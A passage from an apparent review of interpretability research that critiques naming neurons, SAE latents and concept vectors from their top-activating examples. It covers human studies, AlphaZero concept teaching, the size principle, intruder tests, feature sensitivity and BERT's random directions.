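A single nearest neighbour is a poor explanation. People were correct 73 per cent of the time, but after allowing for guesses, they knew the answer less than half the time. This makes sense because one photograph of a dog on a lawn doesn't show whether the dog or the lawn matters, while eight more photographs of dogs in other places would show that it is the dog.

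Experts did no better than lay people, who were told that the strongly activating images were a computer program's "favorite images". With only 23 participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference. But the result makes sense for a task that depends on noticing what pictures have in common. It suggests that researchers can test examples of everyday objects on ordinary volunteers, though this may not be true of tissue samples or chess positions.

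Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen feature maps with ones picked because they looked interpretable. The differences were small and not significant for natural or synthetic images separately, but an analysis combining both types found a small advantage for the hand-picked maps.

The images from the opposite end are negative examples, which a list of nearest neighbours lacks. If the strongly activating images all show round objects on grass and the opposite images show square objects on grass, a person can rule out grass. Several participants said these images were important to their decisions. Some worked by elimination. A participant who recognises which test photograph belongs to the opposite end can choose the other one without understanding why it fits.

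That strategy raises the scores but may not reflect a better understanding of the unit. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the ReLU, and the images at the opposite end have the lowest values, typically well below zero. The ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so a person who learns to recognise the most negative images has learned partly about differences among negative values, which never reach the rest of the network.

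The most extreme negatives are also often too different from the nearest neighbours to help much. If a unit responds to dogs and its opposite images show printed text, the contrast doesn't rule out that the unit also responds to wolves, cats or furry rugs. A picture of a wolf that fails to activate the unit would be more informative. A display could therefore add near misses, which are inputs that resemble the nearest neighbours but score much lower. Finding them takes only a second search for the low-scoring inputs whose embeddings are closest to those of the examples.

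### Why the scores are an upper bound

Borowski and colleagues designed the task to find the best performance people could achieve. Every strongly activating image, for reference or testing, came from the top 110 of 50,000 photographs (0.22 per cent), and the other test image came from the bottom 20. People only had to tell these two extremes apart, but most inputs to a network lie between them.

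Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people with less extreme test images. They kept the same reference images but took the strongly activating test image from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and made the weakly activating one less extreme to match. Even at the 99th percentile, people's performance dropped sharply with natural reference images and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. Performance with natural reference images kept falling as the test images became less extreme.

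Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict on ordinary inputs. So a researcher can't select units that score high at the extremes and assume that people understand how those units behave on ordinary inputs.

One objection to the harder test is that it would be unfair if a unit had a separate cluster of very strong activations. The reference images would then come from that cluster and the test images from elsewhere, and nobody could be expected to connect them. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak with a smoothly declining tail. They conclude that the reference and test images should reflect the same kind of behaviour. This only partly answers the objection, because a unit could respond strongly to grass and half as strongly to fur and still produce one smooth curve. But in that case the examples would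 be misleading, so the lower score would be correct.

### Larger models are not easier to read

Zimmermann and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether better image models have units that are easier to interpret. Larger networks might, because they have more units and could give each concept its own. The researchers compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million labelled pictures and others from 400 million captioned pictures.

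They recruited more than 1,900 people through Mechanical Turk and collected over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. For each model they picked 84 units at random, and 30 people judged each unit. With natural reference images, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model. None of the newer models scored better than GoogLeNet, and the most recent ones scored slightly worse. Natural images again helped more than synthetic ones for every model.

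This is good evidence that scale alone had not made single units easier to interpret, at least for image models of up to 89 million parameters. It is much weaker evidence about concept vectors, because a concept may lie along a direction that combines many units. Each unit alone would then look confusing, even if the examples nearest to the direction were clear. Zimmermann and colleagues note that their approach assumes the network stores features in individual units. Researchers could run the same test on any vector by ranking pictures by their score against it, which could show whether directions from SAEs are easier to interpret.

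Testing every unit with people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that GoogLeNet alone, with about 7,000 units, would need more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automated measures that agree with people. Two simple candidates failed, because units were not reliably easier to interpret when their activation was concentrated in one part of the picture or when they responded to few pictures.

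A more direct approach is to give the task to a second network. It would embed the reference images and the two test images, then choose the test image that is closer to the strongly activating references than to the other references. Paulo and Belrose's embedding score is essentially this test applied to text, where it performed poorly. The method should do better with pictures, but researchers would still have to check whether the same units are easy for the second network and for people. The user study by Pach and colleagues doesn't settle this, because participants judged which set of images looked more alike, not what a unit would respond to.

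### Teaching chess grandmasters

In the studies described so far, people matched new pictures to familiar things like dogs and stripes. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to use examples to teach people concepts they may not already have had. AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human.

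The concept vectors come from comparing the continuation that AlphaZero prefers with worse ones that it also considered. At each step t, let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ its activation in a worse line. The researchers look for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

In practice, the inequality needs some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it. Keeping the sum small leaves most entries of v at zero. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

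The examples of a concept, which Schut and colleagues call prototypes, are other positions where the same inequalities hold for the same v. A position qualifies by passing this test rather than by ranking among the K highest, so some prototypes may pass only narrowly. Unlike a nearest-neighbour search, the test also compares two lines from the same position, and the preferred line has to score higher than the worse one. A general feature of the position, such as having few pieces left on the board, is often much the same in both lines, so it can't satisfy the test on its own.

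Before involving any people, the researchers filtered the concepts by trying to teach them to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. Requiring such a student removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A second filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, keeping only those that could be reconstructed better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games.

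The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. Students trained on prototypes improved much more than the control students on new prototypes of the same concept, but they also improved more on random positions. This suggests that the prototypes were partly just better training material, and that not all of the gain on new prototypes comes from learning the concept.

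The human study involved four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last round at random and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

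| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, and with eight increases and two decreases their standard error can't be below about 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero. That is still decent evidence that the grandmasters improved, but much weaker than it would be with the reported standard error.

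What the grandmasters learned is harder to establish. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising solutions, a player may start to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and argue that players at this level already search routinely for unobvious ideas. That may limit the effect, but the three rounds can't measure it, because the grandmasters studied and were tested on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues made the comparison with random positions only on networks. A simple control would be to teach each grandmaster two of four concepts and test them on all four. If performance rose equally on the taught and untaught concepts, the examples would have taught AlphaZero's general style.

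One concept shows how hard the examples are to interpret. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four on this concept, but the researchers say it is not immediately clear exactly what the two examples have in common.

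If the gains are real, people can learn to use a concept from examples before anyone can describe it. This is one of the main attractions of definition by pointing, but the lack of a description also makes errors hard to detect. A grandmaster could learn a slightly different concept from AlphaZero's, and four new puzzles are too few to reveal the difference.

### Pathologists naming tissue patches

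In a more typical case of expert use, pathologists in Sun and colleagues' tissue study named each latent from its ten strongest patches. Expertise matters here because a lay person could match two patches by colour but wouldn't recognise a gland.

The researchers used the names to check all 74 active latents and found five that responded to flaws in the slides. Three of the ten latents that contributed most to the predictions for prostate tissue carried no diagnostic information and were associated with blur or tissue edges. The researchers set the unwanted latents to zero and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy rose from 0.907 to 0.926 on the breast cancer slides and stayed at 0.916 on the prostate slides, while its AUROC fell by about 0.005 on both.

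These results fit the names the pathologists gave, but they don't test whether the names are right. If a latent named "out of focus" also responded, more weakly, to a type of tumour cell, setting it to zero would remove some useful information too. If other latents carried the same information, the accuracy would barely change, and nobody would notice that the name was incomplete.

The pathologists named patches they had already seen, so the exercise doesn't show whether the names would help anyone predict the response to a new patch. Borowski and colleagues' task could be adapted to test this. A second pathologist would receive only a latent's name and two unseen patches, and would choose the patch that activates the latent more. Drawing some of the patches from the middle of the activation range would show whether the name fits more than the strongest examples. This task would also be harder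 than spotting an intruder among displayed patches, because the second pathologist would have to rely on the name without seeing any examples.

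## What the strongest examples leave out

Nearest neighbours are the top-ranked inputs for a vector or latent, so they aren't a random sample of the inputs it responds to. People are good at learning from random samples, but the same reasoning misleads them when they apply it to top-ranked examples.

### The size principle

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) imagine a learner who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean "Dalmatian" or "dog". If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, "Dalmatian" becomes much more plausible, even though "dog" also fits all four examples. If the word applied to every dog, seeing only Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence.

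They formalise this as the size principle. If n examples are random draws from a concept h, and all of them fall under h, their probability is

p(examples | h) = (1 / size of h)ⁿ

Suppose there are 100 dogs, ten of which are Dalmatians, and three random examples of a concept are all Dalmatians. The probability of drawing those particular examples is 1 in 1,000 if the concept is "Dalmatian" and 1 in 1,000,000 if it is "dog". The examples favour "Dalmatian" by a factor of 1,000, so even someone who started out thinking "dog" was 50 times as likely should now think "Dalmatian" is 20 times as likely.

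Now suppose that the three Dalmatians are the top-activating examples of a latent. A latent that detects all dogs but responds most strongly to Dalmatians would produce the same list as one that detects only Dalmatians. The list is certain in both cases, so the factor is 1 and "dog" is still 50 times as likely as "Dalmatian". Someone who treats the examples as random draws will infer a concept that is too narrow.

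When the strongest examples all show one breed of dog, they may not help to decide between a latent for a single breed and a latent for all dogs that responds most strongly to one breed. Either kind of latent could have produced a list of poodles instead, and if all breeds are equally likely in both cases, the list favours neither explanation.

Showing more top examples makes the mistake worse. If ten Dalmatians were random draws, they would favour the narrow concept by a factor of ten billion, but because they are the top examples, the correct factor is still 1. If the corpus had only ten Dalmatians, the eleventh example would be informative, because a dog detector would return another breed with a fairly high score and a Dalmatian detector would not. But a real corpus may contain thousands of Dalmatians, and nobody looks that far down the list.

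People take some account of how examples were chosen. In five experiments, Lewis and Frank replicated an earlier finding that people generalise more narrowly from examples given by a knowledgeable teacher, though the effect was smaller than in the original study. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people obeyed the size principle more often when told explicitly that the examples were random draws from the concept, though not consistently. It is therefore worth telling viewers that they are looking at the ten strongest examples, but this probably won't fully correct their conclusions.

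### How meaning changes with strength

The problem with the Dalmatians matters in practice because some latents respond to different things at different strengths. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows one such latent, from a model that sorts news articles by topic. The latent's strongest examples are about nuclear weapons. Examples that activate it less strongly mention troops in Afghanistan, a threat from Pakistan and a planned military operation, so it seems to respond to international conflict in general, and most strongly to nuclear weapons.

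Another of their latents responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle. Its weaker examples include a space probe and Star Trek, which are related, but also a sentence in which someone "shuttled" between places. "Space Shuttle" is too narrow a name for this latent, and "spacecraft" doesn't cover the verb.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a bigger change in a neuron of the image classifier ResNet-50, which responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals. Sled dogs may be the connection. To measure how much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest inputs, they also set each neuron to zero, recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images, and added up the sizes of the changes.

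| Strongest images | Share of all images | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

The strongest 15 images each have, on average, almost nine times the effect of an average image, but together they account for only about 0.25% of the total. This probably somewhat understates the importance of strong activations, because the total includes thousands of changes too small to matter in practice. The figures would also be higher for SAE latents, which are zero on most inputs. Even so, someone who names a neuron from its top 15 images has seen very little of what it does.

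### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose tested whether weaker examples also make sense to people. In their test, a judge sees five short texts. Four activate the same latent and come from the same activation decile, and the fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it. The judge has to find the intruder, and no one has to put the concept into words. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time.

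People found the intruder 65 per cent of the time on average across 56 latents in the SmolLM2 SAEs, and 78 per cent of the time in the highest deciles. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer about 56 per cent of the time overall and 73 per cent in the highest deciles. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the latents and below 30 per cent on one in seven.

Paulo and Belrose were the human judges themselves, which probably raised the scores, and other people might well do worse. They knew how SAE latents tend to behave, and because they answered 10 to 20 questions per latent, they could remember a latent from earlier questions. They shuffled the order of the latents to limit this, and they didn't know which decile the examples came from.

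The latents that were easy for the human judges were mostly easy for language models too. The rank correlation between the human scores and those of Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 0.85, though Sonnet's scores were mostly lower. Sonnet answered each question with no memory of earlier examples. Agreement depends on using a capable model, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored only 27 per cent and had a correlation of 0.64 with the human judges.

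The two people's scores also correlated with each other at 0.87 over 40 latents. That is surprisingly high, because with only three to five questions per latent, luck alone should produce sizeable differences. They may have answered the same questions, in which case the correlation partly reflects which questions were easy.

Accuracy fell as activations weakened, and was up to 20 per cent higher in the strongest decile than in the weakest. But it stayed well above chance in every decile, and for the easiest latents overall it was above 75 per cent even in their weakest deciles. Weak activations are therefore not just noise, at least for the easiest latents.

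The test is fairly easy in one respect, because the intruder is usually unrelated to the other four texts. All five texts have markers around some of their words, but the intruder's are placed at random, so a judge can also pick it out because the marked words seem arbitrary. A high score shows that people can tell activating texts from random ones, but not that they know where the concept ends.

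### Intruders from another decile

Four weak examples can resemble each other and still have nothing to do with the strongest ones. A latent that responded strongly to grass and weakly to fur could score well in every decile. To test whether a latent's meaning changes between deciles, Paulo and Belrose used five texts that all activate the same latent, four from one decile and an intruder from another. This time Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, with no human judges.

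If a latent only detects whether a concept is present, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and the judge should score about 20 per cent. If the latent measures degree, such as how harsh a criticism is, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. It shouldn't matter whether the intruder is the strong text or the weak one.

The results fit neither prediction. Llama found a text from the weakest decile 51 per cent of the time when the other four came from the strongest. When most of the texts were weak, it did no better than chance, and it scored only about 13 per cent when the intruder among them was strong. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the latents can't both be simple detectors and represent a single concept. They also see no clear evidence of latents that measure degree perfectly.

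The asymmetry makes sense if the concept becomes blurred at lower strengths. A fox stands out among four Dalmatians. But a Dalmatian among a fox, a wolf, a sheepskin rug and a brown sofa looks like the best example of whatever they have in common, and the judge is more likely to pick the sofa. This would also explain why the score is below chance.

A latent that switched from grass to fur would give a different result, because a patch of grass among four patches of fur is as easy to spot as a patch of fur among four patches of grass. The low score for strong intruders suggests that such switches are uncommon in these SAEs, though an average over many latents could easily hide a few. Intruders would probably be easy to spot in both directions for ResNet-50's snow-and-dogs neuron.

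The top examples of a typical latent seem relevant to its weaker activations, but they make the concept look more clearly defined than it is.

### When the latent stays silent

The opposite error is to infer a concept that is too broad. A latent whose examples are all harmful requests may respond to only some harmful requests, and no list of activating examples can show the ones that don't activate it.

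Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each latent they collected 15 short texts that activate it, ten from the top of the ranking and five drawn with a preference for strong activations. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

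They didn't give the model a description of the latent, because a vague description would produce texts that lacked the relevant concept, and the latent would wrongly seem insensitive. They also excluded latents that often stopped responding when their own examples were shortened, because a latent that needs a long context would seem insensitive when tested on short texts.

Of 10,000 latents sampled from an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 passed these and other checks, and 1,347 of those scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability. Yet 82 of the 1,347 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

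Bad luck may explain some of the 82, since a latent that responds to 70 per cent of similar texts has a 15 per cent chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten. But such a latent has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of responding to two or fewer, so bad luck can't explain many of the 23.

Poor sensitivity therefore affects about 6 per cent of the clear latents that passed the checks. The checks removed nearly four fifths of the latents in SAEs of this size, including all the rare ones, and poor sensitivity could be more common among those. The new texts also imitate mostly strong examples, so a latent could respond to all of them and still miss many less typical instances of the concept.

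Annotators compared the generated texts with activating examples without knowing where each one came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 texts that had failed to activate the latent as "indistinguishable" from the examples, and 83 per cent of 24 texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

This shows that the failures aren't due to bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini. The latent may represent the concept people see in the examples but respond to it unreliably, or it may represent something narrower that people can't see, such as a turn of phrase typical of one kind of website. Either way, people who rely on the examples will expect the latent to respond when it doesn't.

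Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Sensitivity also declined with size in seven other SAE designs. One likely cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a latent for mathematics might not activate on algebra if another latent represents algebra. Larger SAEs have more of these specific latents.

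### Detection, separation and approximation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, provide definitions that keep these errors apart. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. They then define three increasingly strict relations between the two sets:

- Detection: the latent is active on every instance of the concept, apart from a set with zero probability. It may also be active on other inputs.
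- Separation: the latent is active on every instance of the concept and on nothing else in the data.
- Approximation: the two sets match up to a small error, including on possible inputs outside the data.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 dogs. A latent's precision is the share of its activating inputs that are dogs, its recall is the share of the dogs that activate it, and its F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

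| Latent | Dogs that activate it | Other inputs that activate it | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| C | 100 | 300 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |

All three latents could have the same ten dogs at the top of their rankings. Latent A separates dogs from everything else, C detects dogs without separating them, and B does neither. Latent A could still fail at approximation if it also responded to cartoon bears, which the corpus doesn't contain.

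Geometry also limits what one latent can separate. In an SAE with a ReLU, a latent is active on everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can separate a concept only if such a boundary can put all instances on one side and everything else on the other. Several latents together can separate some concepts that a single latent can't, because the region where they are all active has several boundaries.

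For example, Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3 embeddings of ten classes of pictures. In one SAE, the best single latent for tench (a fish) had an F1 of 0.446, while requiring five latents to be active together raised it to 0.768. Each of those latents may respond to many things besides tench, so naming them one at a time would miss what they pick out together.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on the first letters of tokens, where there is no doubt about which tokens belong to a concept. For each letter, they looked for latents that respond to at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with it, and chose the one that responds to the fewest tokens overall. This latent closely matched the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The latent for "b", for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". They think the SAEs learned something closer to "the letter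 near the start".

A rule describing the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was 0.55. A plausible reason is that tests often contain about as many activating as non-activating tokens, whereas most tokens in a vocabulary are non-activating. If 5 per cent of tokens activate a latent and a rule classifies 93 per cent of each kind correctly, more than half of the tokens it labels as activating will be non-activating, and its F1 will be 0.57. So a description can score well on a small balanced test and still be poor at identifying which tokens in the vocabulary activate the latent.

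The missing instances often activate another latent. In one SAE, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with the letter, and 306 of them activated a latent for the fragment "st". The "st" latent also responds to "estanding", which doesn't begin with "s". Across the SAEs, almost all of the latents that activated in place of a general one also responded to tokens outside what the general latent covers, and about half of their tokens didn't begin with the letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore think absorption can be an overlap between two concepts that the SAE learned, rather than a specific concept nested inside a general one.

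### Sampling across the range

The simplest way to correct an overly narrow interpretation is to draw examples at random from all the inputs that activate the latent. The size principle then applies again, so if ten random activating inputs are all Dalmatians, the latent very probably responds only to Dalmatians.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing examples for a language model that writes descriptions of latents. Descriptions based on only the strongest examples were concise and specific but didn't cover the weaker activations. Those based on random examples covered more of the activations, but sometimes described the strongest ones less well. Sampling from each activation decile could produce descriptions so broad that they meant little.

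It is odd that the last two methods differ much, because deciles contain equal numbers of inputs, so four examples from each decile are, on average, the same mix as 40 random ones. The main advantage of deciles is that no part of the range can be missing by chance. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research group EleutherAI samples from ten deciles, while the N2G method takes up to 16 random activating examples.

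The number of examples also matters. If a tenth of a latent's activations have a second meaning, a random sample of ten has a 35 per cent chance of containing no instance of it, while a sample of 40 has only a 1.5 per cent chance. A person can read 40 short texts for one latent, but probably not for thousands of latents.

Adding weaker examples can make descriptions too broad. Someone who sees examples about nuclear weapons, troops and a political dispute may label the concept "politics". It helps to show strong and weak examples separately and print the activation next to each one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a reasonable compromise, with up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activation range.

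Random sampling also makes a latent's score depend on which examples are drawn. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated its random draws of activating examples and measured how much the interpretability scores of the same latents changed. In one common test, a language model uses a description to predict how strongly each token activates the latent. For Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in this score, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 per cent. The ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as would be expected by chance. A score from a single draw is therefore a poor basis for choosing latents, and averaging over several would be better.

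### Near misses and the whole distribution

Correcting an interpretation that is too broad takes near misses, which are similar inputs that don't activate the latent. Weaker examples aren't enough, because they all activate it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests descriptions on up to 50 near misses per latent, chosen because they activate another latent with a similar decoder direction. For a latent that responds to nuclear weapons, these might be texts about nuclear power. They are a harder test than random texts, which even a description as vague as "politics" could often rule out.

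The texts that Tian and colleagues generated are another source of near misses. They were meant to imitate the latent's examples, so those that fail to activate it are probably close to the edge of what it responds to. Showing five of these next to five activating texts would quickly reveal poor sensitivity, even if nobody could say how the two groups differed.

Neither kind of example shows how common each meaning is. For that, viewers need the full distribution of activations. Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool that displays a histogram of each latent's activations and lets users choose the range it draws examples from. They used it to find the change from nuclear weapons to international conflict. Oikarinen and Weng instead chart which kinds of image make up each part of a neuron's activation range. Their chart shows at a glance that the dogs appear at lower activations than the snow,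 but it requires labels for the images or a second network to supply them.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) attaches concepts to parts of a neuron's activation range. For each concept, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on labelled examples and assigns the concept a range around the mean. These ranges can overlap. For example, if two concepts have means of 2 and 3, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each range extends two standard deviations either side of its mean, an activation of 2.5 fits both. Narrower ranges reduce the overlap but leave out more instances of each concept.

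Kerrigan and colleagues also let users type in their own text and see whether it activates the latent, so people can invent near misses. The five PhD students who tried the tool liked it but often wanted to see more of the original articles. If a user copied an example into the text box, its activations could differ from those displayed, because the surrounding text in the article had influenced the displayed values. A near miss is therefore convincing only if its context is similar to the original example's. Otherwise, the change in context may be why the latent did not activate.

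A latent is zero on most inputs, so researchers can sample examples from the inputs where it is nonzero. A bare concept vector has no such natural cutoff, because every patch has some cosine similarity with it. Researchers could instead draw examples from several levels of similarity, going down until the patches look no different from random ones. The level where that happens would also be useful to report, because it shows roughly how far the vector's apparent meaning extends.

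## Changing the corpus and trying random directions

Sampling from the whole activation range shows what a direction responds to within one corpus, but the result may differ in another corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues came across this problem when they looked up the top sentences for neuron 221 in the final layer of the language model BERT.

With the same model, the neuron's top sentences differed across three corpora. Those from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Anyone who saw only these would conclude that the neuron represents song titles, or perhaps questions of that form. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In those from a sample of online novels, characters took out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

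### Neurons against random directions

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 passages from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from novels. They represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer activation at the marker it adds to the start of every input. This activation is a list of 768 numbers, one for each neuron. For comparison, they also ranked the sentences by their inner product with random directions, which combine all 768 numbers.

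Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set contained the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither found one | They disagreed |
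|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The random directions did as well as the neurons. Their patterns were also about as strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for neurons and 5.1 for random sentences. With so few sets, the true rate for neurons could still be about 20 percentage points above or below the rate for random directions, so the study rules out a large advantage for neurons but not a moderate one.

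The corpus seems to have mattered more than the direction. Counting neurons and random directions together, both annotators found a pattern in 42 of the 46 sets from Quora and Wikipedia, but in 5 of the 12 sets from novels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, but this figure is less reliable than the others. The neuron sets from the four corpora add up to 25, so either the annotators didn't judge 25 neurons in every corpus or the published counts leave out some of their work. A single set can also contain more than one pattern. The study is better evidence that random directions look meaningful than of how often a neuron's apparent meaning changes.

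### Why almost any direction produces a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations, which probably all contribute. One is that each corpus occupies its own region of activation space. They trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's corpus from its activation, and it was highly accurate. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the direction is (1, 0). If the top Quora questions lie near (5, 10) and the top Wikipedia passages near (5, −10), both groups score about 5, but they are 20 units apart, so there is no reason to expect them to share a topic.

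This explains why the patterns differ between corpora. To explain why patterns appear at all, Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that sentences with similar activations tend to be alike throughout activation space. The top ten sentences for a direction often come from the cluster that extends furthest along it, and a cluster usually has a theme. The same applies to a random direction, since it also has some cluster at its far end.

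The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. In about half of the random sets, at least one annotator found a pattern, and the annotators varied widely, from 0.56 patterns per set for one person to 1.6 for another. Some of the patterns in random sets may be genuine, since some topics are common in each corpus. Imagination alone can't explain the gap between 14 and 80 per cent, because the annotators didn't know which sets were random. The outliers that appear in many lists can't explain it either, because the effect remained after they were removed.

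### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model could represent a concept:

- Global: instances of the concept become more common along one direction, whatever the starting point.
- Dataset-level: the same is true, but only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- Local: instances form a cluster, but there is no direction along which they become steadily more common.

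A direction's top ten sentences could all be about mathematics in any of these cases. Only a global concept would justify calling the direction "mathematics" without also naming the corpus.

To look for global concepts, they divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 words and symbols appeared in each fifth. A word had a trend if its count rose at every step or fell at every step. Five counts in random order would show a trend 1.7 per cent of the time. In any one corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs had a trend, but only 1.9 per cent had one in all four corpora.

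The 1.9 per cent can't be compared directly with the 1.7 per cent, which applies to a single corpus. If the trends in the four corpora were unrelated, about 0.5 per cent of combinations would have a trend in all four, and less than 0.1 per cent would have one in the same direction each time. In fact, 1.6 per cent had a trend in the same direction each time, or about 15 words per neuron. Some directions in BERT therefore have the same word trends across all four corpora.

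Hardly anyone would name a neuron after these words, though. The most frequent were the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was". The test favours common words because their counts are less noisy, so it may have missed global concepts that involve rarer words.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to show that the annotators were mainly noticing local concepts. For each sentence in a top-ten list, they found its ten nearest neighbours in the full activation space and made a histogram of its inner products with them. They made a second histogram of the inner products between sentences in the list. The locality score is the overlap between the two:

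L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

h₁(i) and h₂(i) are the heights of bar i in the two histograms. If the heights are 0, 2 and 8 in one and 4, 4 and 2 in the other, the score is 4/16, or 0.25. A score near 1 means the top sentences are about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours.

Sets with a pattern scored 0.026 on average, compared with 0.010 for sets without one. The difference was significant overall (p = 0.0004), but among individual corpora it was significant at the 0.05 level only for Quora and the novels. Both scores are close to zero. Narrow histogram bars could partly explain this, but a strong version of the local explanation predicts much more overlap.

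The comparison group is also a problem. In the random sample of Wikipedia, both annotators found a pattern in all 11 sets from neurons and random directions. The score for "meaningless" sets in that corpus must therefore come from random sentences or from sets missing from the published counts. If it comes from random sentences, a lower score is unsurprising, because random sentences are usually far apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that the score can't show whether sentences are close because of a local concept or a global one. Local order is still the most plausible explanation, but the results for random directions support it better than the locality score does.

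### What a coherent list is evidence for

If neurons produce a pattern 80 per cent of the time and random directions do so 82 per cent of the time, finding a pattern is not evidence that a neuron is special. It does show that BERT places similar sentences near each other, but almost any direction would show this.

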